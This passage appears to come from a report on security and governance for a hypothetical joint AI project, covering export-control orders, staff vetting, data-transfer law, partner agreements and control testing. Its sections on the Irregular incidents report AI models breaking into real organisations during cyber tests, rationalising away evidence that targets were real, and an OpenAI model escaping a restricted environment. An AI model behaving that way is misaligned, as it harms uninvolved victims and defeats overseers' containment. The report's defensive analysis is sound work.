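Commerce's choice of legal provisions was also odd. One of them concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a nurse in Canada. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

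The stronger legal arguments were against the order, but no court decided the matter. Legion dropped its lawsuit after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and A would probably have to do the same. A's systems therefore need to cope with such an order whether or not it is lawful.

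### New controls in Washington and Beijing

In November 2026 BIS restricted some remote use without treating it as an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

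This rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, not on the nationality of the people who log in. If B ran the project from a data centre in Malaysia, it would need to know who owned D. The rule also removes a control category for model weights that was never enforced. A therefore can't rely on the published list to learn of new licence requirements, because another letter could impose one overnight.

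On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers installing a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or programming interface, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June. The draft also exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If D's engineers in Shanghai built a testing agent for A, D would have to check the Chinese list before sending it, and A would have to check the American list before sending anything back.

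### What to record before an order arrives

Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, argued that the June shutdown would have been far smaller if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have to store an enormous number of identity documents in case of an order that might never come. Collecting nationalities intrudes much less on privacy in a joint project, which has a few hundred named users whose employers have already seen their identity documents.

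US employers must check every new employee's right to work, so Anthropic probably knew which of its own staff were foreign. But that would not have been enough unless the information was in a form its access system could use within minutes.

| Attribute | How the partners check it | What A's access system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Status under US export law | The employer inspects a passport and any visa or residence card | "US person", or the relevant countries |
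| Current location | Travel notices, compared with network records | The country, for that session |
| Employer and ultimate owner | Company registers, at the start and after any sale | Two countries |
| Person behind a program or AI agent | A's registration record | A link to that person's entry |

Network records are the weakest of these checks, because a user can make a connection appear to come from another country. Passport checks stay current for longer, but A should repeat them when a visa expires or someone reports a new citizenship. As with vetting, D can send A just the result and its date. D should still keep the documents ready because, according to Shipman & Goodwin, BIS expects a licence application for a foreign employee to include copies of the passport, visa, arrival record and work permit.

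The last row of the table matters because people often use models indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for internal tools and agents that pass requests to a restricted model, and for settings that switch to it automatically. If A blocked a foreign researcher's account, the researcher might still reach the model through a coding assistant.

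With these attributes in place, A could add one condition to its access rules:

Only US persons who are in the United States and work for a US company, or people on the exemption list, should have access to a restricted model.

A could then restrict a model by changing one setting instead of editing hundreds of accounts. The system should refuse anyone whose status is not recorded. A also needs an older, unrestricted model ready for the people it cuts off. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so its customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8.

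Practising the change would show which staff could still do the work. Suppose A employs eight enclave engineers, three of them US persons, and needs two on duty at all times. That takes 336 hours of work a week, but the three US persons, working 40 hours each, supply only 120. A would have to train other staff or pause the model at night. It could not lawfully fill the gap by hiring only Americans.

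### The case against sorting staff by nationality

US law forbids most employers to reject workers because of their citizenship status or national origin, unless another law requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had mixed its export checks with its right-to-work checks and demanded foreign passports from permanent residents, whom the export rules exempt. A should therefore ask about export status only after hiring someone, ask everyone in the same role, and keep the answers apart from hiring records.

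Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will steal. Suppose A has 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are foreign and 700 are American, and that one foreigner in 200 would steal secrets, compared with one American in 1,000. These invented rates make foreigners five times as likely to steal. Excluding all 300 would remove, on average, 1.5 thieves and 298.5 honest people, and leave 0.7 thieves among the Americans. A two-person rule would guard against thieves in both groups without excluding anyone.

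Some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, often through relatives at home, which is an argument for restricting access by nationality. This danger is real, but the legal distinction between US and foreign persons is a poor guide to it. A permanent resident with family in such a country counts as a US person, while a German with no ties to any hostile government counts as foreign.

Broad exclusions can harm security too. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees from the weights could exclude researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry quoted by Kahn, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home and work there.

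A should therefore record nationality so that it can obey export law, but leave it out of everyday decisions about whom to trust.

### How defence programmes handle dual nationals

Multinational weapons programmes have faced this problem for decades. The State Department considered every nationality a person had held, but foreign contractors who excluded a colleague on that basis could break their own country's discrimination law.

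Since 2011, section 126.18 of the US arms-export rules (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR) has allowed a foreign company already approved to receive unclassified military technology to share it with employees who hold a second or different nationality. The employee must either have a security clearance from the host government or pass the company's own screening and sign a secrecy agreement. The company checks for substantive contacts with embargoed countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or continuing allegiance. These contacts create a presumption of risk, but nationality alone doesn't bar anyone. The company keeps its screening records for five years.

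A could use the same test for its most sensitive roles, because it comes closer to measuring the danger. But screening for contacts means asking people about their families and holidays, and a spy would lie in response. The exemption also covers only regular employees, including some full-time, long-term contractors, so most freelance data workers would not qualify. And A could not apply the test on its own authority after an order like the one in June. The second letter of 26 June was somewhat similar, since it exempted organisations together with their foreign staff, but that exemption took two weeks.

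### Moving patient data and monitoring staff

European data law treats remote access more strictly than US export law traditionally has. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data may leave the EU only if the European Commission considers the destination's protection adequate, the parties adopt approved safeguards such as standard contract clauses, or a narrow exception applies. The EU's data protection authorities count viewing by an outside organisation in another country as a transfer, even if no file moves. If A's researchers in California looked at patient records on C's servers, C would have transferred those records to the United States.

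C avoids this by training its part of the model in Germany and sending A only checked scores. If C sent the trained component instead, it would also have to establish whether the component was anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that the anonymity of a model trained on personal data depends on how likely somebody is to extract the data. C would therefore need the results of simulated attacks for legal reasons as well as technical ones.

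Permission to transfer data can also end. The EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers. A lower EU court upheld the third in September 2025. The United States also has restrictions of its own. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) restricts certain countries' and people's access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. If an American hospital joined the project, A would have to check D's data workers against that rule.

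Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider that receives a valid order must hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored, including in Europe. But the GDPR doesn't recognise a foreign order by itself unless an international agreement supports it, so a provider could break one law by obeying the other. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent, though he said it had never happened. If C ever rented machines from an American company, it should keep the encryption keys itself, so that the provider could hand over only unreadable files.

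A German works council, which represents employees, also has a say in introducing technical systems that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The log of Weber's activity is probably such a system, so before the project starts, C should agree with its council on what A may see. C could check Weber's laptop itself and tell A only whether it passed, which would also reduce the personal data leaving Germany.

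### An order at 5 p.m. on a Friday

Suppose Commerce sends A the same order at 5 p.m. in Washington, when it is 11 p.m. in Germany. The order covers A's main model and every foreign person. D is an American company with foreign staff. The numbers are invented.

| Partner | Who or what loses access | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 40 researchers and 5 of 8 enclave engineers | The training job; work on other models |
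| B | Foreign technicians lose escorted entry to the enclave | Power, cooling and fault reports |
| C | Weber and her colleagues can't submit tests or receive results | Hospital work and the smaller model in Germany |
| D | 34 of 40 evaluators | Data labelling, which doesn't use the model |

A's duty officer sets the model to "restricted" as soon as somebody reads the letter. A must also end existing sessions and stop any agents acting for people who have lost access. The officer records the time of each step and messages every partner. At 5:30 a lawyer checks whether the order covers anything the rule missed, such as an American evaluator working from Berlin.

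If three of the five people who hold shares of the decryption key for the weights are foreign, A should suspend them too, but the remaining two could not then restart the model. A should have made sure beforehand that a likely order would leave at least three holders.

The training job runs under its own identity, so it can continue if the three remaining engineers can supervise it. Stopping it for the 18 days that the June controls lasted would cost about $13 million at the earlier hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour. Without nationality records, A would have to lock out all its American staff too, and stop the job.

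The order may also cover C's smaller model. If it covers only the main model, the hospital can keep using the smaller one. If it covers every model A has made, A can stop sending updates but can't take back the copy in Germany, and it needs legal advice on whether C may keep using that copy.

On Saturday, A applies for exemptions, first for the enclave engineers and then for D's evaluators. The test was designed for 40 evaluators over 28 days, and six can't finish it in that time. A should extend the test and delay the model's release until D's full team can return. Otherwise, the order would leave the public with a less thoroughly tested model.

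## Agreements, audits and responses to a breach

Most of the project's controls depend on prior agreement between the partners. For example, A's duty officer can keep B's technicians out of B's own data hall only if B has already agreed to it. A can set a rule for its weights, but other companies' staff have to follow it, so the partners need a written agreement and a way to check whether they are keeping it.

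### What to put in writing

The usual reference is NIST's *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (SP 800-47), revised in 2021. It divides an exchange into four phases: planning, setup, maintenance and termination. The guidance covers any transfer between organisations, including permanent network links, email and disks sent by post. So A needs terms for D's evaluators, who only use a remote desktop, as much as for B, which runs the machines.

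Hurel and colleagues sort protective measures into technical, procedural and contractual, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Shared responsibility is risky because each side may assume the other is doing the work. A should make one named person responsible for each measure, even if several people help. The terms below are invented.

| Question | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Who owns each asset and sets its rules? | A owns the weights and code, B the machines, C the patient records and the expert trained on them, D its test questions. Each owner's rules apply wherever the asset is |
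| What is the minimum security level? | RAND's SL3 for any system that holds weights; phishing-resistant login for everyone |
| Who may inspect whom? | An owner may inspect any partner that holds its assets, twice a year with notice and once without |
| How quickly must partners report an incident? | By phone within an hour of suspecting one, and in writing within 24 hours |
| Who can suspend a partner? | An owner can cut off access to its own assets at once; expelling a partner takes three votes of four |
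| How does a departing partner prove deletion? | A list of every copy, destruction of the keys, a certificate for each drive, and an inspection within 30 days |

The reporting deadline should run from the first suspicion, because a partner that waits for proof may wait for weeks. European data law usually gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. That would be too slow for A, because a thief could copy a 250 GB version of the weights in about that time over a link capped at 1 MB per second. The agreement should also let D warn A about a problem it found while working for another client, without naming that client. An ordinary confidentiality clause might forbid this.

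Inspection rights need equally careful wording. B can't let A's staff move freely among other customers' machines, so an independent auditor could inspect the machines and report to both companies. D's right to report on A is harder to protect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers know this only because METR told them, and they would have learned nothing from the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

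METR has since obtained better terms. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that METR's researchers would get the same kind of access as Anthropic's employees. D should ask for the right to publish its conclusions. The agreement should let A remove only secrets and let D say how much A removed.

A should have to give a written reason for any suspension within a day, and an outside arbitrator should decide within a week whether the suspension stands, so that A can't use suspension to end an embarrassing test.

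Some partners are also too important to remove quickly. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 but kept buying Turkish parts for years, because Turkish firms made about 900 of the aircraft's parts. Similarly, A can ban B's technicians in minutes, but it has to keep using B's machines until it has others.

Deletion is the hardest promise to check, because nobody can prove that a copy doesn't exist. Encryption helps if B has only ever held encrypted files, because A can then make B's forgotten backups unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. This doesn't work for anything a partner has seen unencrypted, such as the answers D collected. D may also need those answers later to defend its findings, so a neutral third party could hold a sealed copy for two years and then destroy it.

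### Testing the promises

A signed agreement shows only what the partners intended, so A also needs to test what their systems do, using pass marks that everyone accepted in advance. The pass marks below are invented.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration check, before every run and hourly during it | Tries to reach an outside server from each test machine, by every possible route | Nothing gets out, and the check notices every route that A opened on purpose |
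| Attempted theft, twice a year | A hired team with an evaluator's login and a technician's badge tries to take a 250 GB dummy file | A stops the transfer within 24 hours, and no drive leaves the building |
| Removal drill, monthly | Suspends a test account at each partner; once a year, suspends all of D's accounts | Transcripts and the enclave refuse the account within five minutes, everything else within an hour |
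| Recovery drill, twice a year | Rebuilds the service on clean machines, with two of the five key holders absent | The model runs within 48 hours from correctly signed files, and A loses at most an hour of training |

A has to open a route on purpose to test whether the check works, because a broken check also reports that nothing got out. The hired team should never touch the real weights, since a successful test would then be a real theft. The team also needs B's written permission, without which it might break computer-misuse law and could disturb B's other customers.

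The 24-hour limit for the attempted theft comes from the cap on data leaving the enclave. At 10 kB per second, a thief can send out 864 MB in a day, which is about 0.35% of the 250 GB version of the weights or 2% of the 40 GB version.

Passing one test is weak evidence that a control works. Even if a control passes ten independent tests in a row, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Getting that upper bound below 5% takes 59 passes in a row. Software can run that many removal drills, but hiring a team for weeks at a time to make 59 theft attempts would cost too much. A should therefore treat a failed theft attempt as evidence only that this team did not find a way in during the time it had.

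The agreement must also specify what happens after a failed check. If D's test machines fail the configuration check, the run should not start until they pass, even if that delays a release. Otherwise, whoever reads the result will be under pressure to overlook a failure.

### The incidents at Irregular

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google learned in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests in which nobody had run such a check. The tests used simulated networks, built by the security firm Irregular, to find out whether the models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of Irregular's test machines had a live internet connection that they should not have had, so the models could reach organisations that had no part in the tests.

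Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that a source told Axios the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. The source added that such tests typically have internet access.

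| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest known incident, involving an Anthropic model |
| May | Google's three incidents |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops its cyber tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents |
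| 4 August | OpenAI discloses |
| 5 August | Meta discloses |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

The date for Meta comes from a letter that the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent to the company's chief executive. The office demanded a time-stamped account of the incident, the isolation standards that applied to the test, and Meta's procedure for notifying victims.

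### Which checks were missing

Anthropic said that either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every route to the internet before the runs began, watching the logs as the tests ran, or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had usually reviewed only a sample of the records from such tests.

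Reading a random sample of test runs was very unlikely to reveal the break-ins. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved a break-in. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Trying to open an outside web page from each test machine would have taken seconds and would probably have exposed the fault before any model started work.

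Anthropic's full search overlooked one set of records, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, while collecting material for METR's investigation. Anthropic reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. A partner's first count of incidents is therefore provisional, and the agreement should require the partner to update it.

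The work was also rushed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations. The company also explained that ordinary monitoring tools work poorly in hacking tests because they flag nearly everything the model does. That makes bad behaviour hard to spot, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking whether a machine is online.

Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, state what is off limits, and have a monitor that can stop a run. Testers should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may mislead the model.

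OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its arrangements with testers. Its list would make a good one-page form for A and D to sign before each run: the scope, whether internet access is on, which safeguards are off, who holds the credentials, who is monitoring the run, what would stop it, and whom to call.

### Who took responsibility

Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that many factors had contributed, but approached the fixes as though it alone were responsible. Anthropic's approach is more useful to A, because a lab can't control a supplier's competence but can refuse to start a test until it has seen the result of the check.

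*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the case was mainly about managing a supplier, because four labs had not independently lost control of four models. This is right about the open connection, but it doesn't fully excuse the labs' models. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure, after concluding that its models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

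### How the labs and Irregular disclosed

Irregular says it told all the affected labs in late July. If so, Google waited about seven weeks before publicly confirming its incidents, and did so on the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Google said it had contacted the affected organisations, which matters more to them than a public statement. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

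Irregular then published its own account, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented. The account describes the disclosures as one underlying issue and gives no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins a single incident. He also noted that the account gives no dates, names nobody responsible for the fixes, and includes no criteria that outsiders could use to check them.

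Britain's AI Security Institute had a separate case that summer, in tests where it had deliberately enabled internet access. It detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI, whose model caused two of the 19 events, until 3 August. The one-hour rule in the hypothetical agreement would have required notice six days earlier. The Institute was relatively open about the case, publishing the number of events, the models involved and the times of detection, and promising an independent review.

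The victims had signed no agreement, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. An agreement between A and D should therefore specify which of them warns a harmed outsider, by when, and who pays for the repairs.

### Why the Hugging Face incident was separate

OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI describes that incident as separate, and it did not involve Irregular. OpenAI explained that it began during an internal evaluation in a restricted environment, which the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In Irregular's tests, somebody had left the connection open.

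OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Without that disclosure, the faults at Irregular might have gone unnoticed for longer. A's configuration check would have caught the open connection at Irregular but not an unknown flaw in a properly sealed environment, so the check has to continue during the run.

### American and European rules for outside collaborators

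Large public programmes have to write such terms for many partners at once. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to combine government laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. The order requires the Energy Secretary to set uniform cybersecurity and data-access standards for collaborators from outside the federal government, covering classification, privacy and export control. The Secretary must also establish strict vetting of users, model-sharing agreements, and rules on who owns inventions.

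The EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Under its 2021 regulation, access to the EU's share of computing time depends largely on whether a user is based in the EU or an associated country. A governing board sets the general conditions, and a hosting centre runs each machine. Users in the same category must get the same security and quality of service. The centres' mandatory audits cover running costs and the computing time each user receives.

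| | Genesis Mission | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the security rules | One department, for all outside collaborators | A common board, with each hosting centre responsible for its own machine |
| Main test for access | Vetting and authorisation of the user | Where the user is based, and the merits of the project |
| Main concern | Protecting sensitive data and models | Sharing computing time fairly |

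Weber would probably find it easier to get time on a European machine, because C is in Germany. The American programme would look more closely at her because she is a foreign national. The American approach suits A's weights better, since A cares who reads a file and not only which country the reader's employer is in. But an order to write strict standards doesn't contain the detailed rules, and A would need to see those before relying on them. The European approach suits C's smaller model, whose loss A could accept.

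### Whether a multinational AI project could be secure

Some researchers want governments to go further and build the most advanced AI together. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single highly secure institution that would have the exclusive right to develop such systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could match people at most intellectual work.)

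Opponents argue that such a project would involve more people, governments and suppliers, any of which could leak. A member government could also steal from the project without having to break in. Supporters answer that several countries together could afford better buildings, guards and chips than one could alone. They add that staff from different governments would watch one another, and that a spy would find it harder to recruit two guards who answer to different governments.

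Whether a joint project increases the risk of a leak depends partly on what would happen without it. Suppose one national project has a 5% chance of a leak each year, and a joint project has twice that, 10%, because it has more partners. If five countries would otherwise each build a comparable model, the chance that at least one leaks is 23%, so the joint project more than halves the risk. Critics tend to compare the joint project with a single national project, while supporters tend to compare it with all five.

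The critics have good historical evidence about weak partners. The Americans relied on Britain's vetting when Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic-bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British team. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium-enrichment company. He translated secret German centrifuge documents there and took what he learned to Pakistan's nuclear programme. In 2016 a hacker stole about 30 GB of data, some of it on the F-35, from an Australian subcontractor with about 50 employees.

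The leader of a joint programme can also be the partner whose security fails. Theodore Hall, another Manhattan Project spy, was American, as was Edward Snowden, the contractor whose 2013 leaks exposed British as well as American intelligence secrets.

Partners have also caught each other's spies, though slowly. American codebreakers helped to expose Fuchs in 1949, four years after the bomb was built. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, had been selling allied secrets to Russia for more than four years when the FBI tipped off Canada in 2011. Monitoring by partners limits the damage when a spy passes on new documents every month, but it is much less useful for model weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

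These cases can't establish whether joint programmes leak more often than national ones, because famous leaks are easy to list but nobody knows how many programmes had no leak or an undetected one. The cases are better evidence of how leaks happen: a partner accepts somebody else's vetting, or a subcontractor's employee sees more than the job requires.

Urenco's later history suggests a workable compromise. When France adopted its centrifuges in the 2000s, the agreement let French operators run the machines as "black boxes", without access to the design. Governments in a joint AI project could likewise use the model, inspect the site and hold shares of the key, while a small staff in one enclave handled the weights. The project would have to refuse any member that wanted its own copy, and the founders would need to agree on this before the model became valuable enough to cause a dispute.
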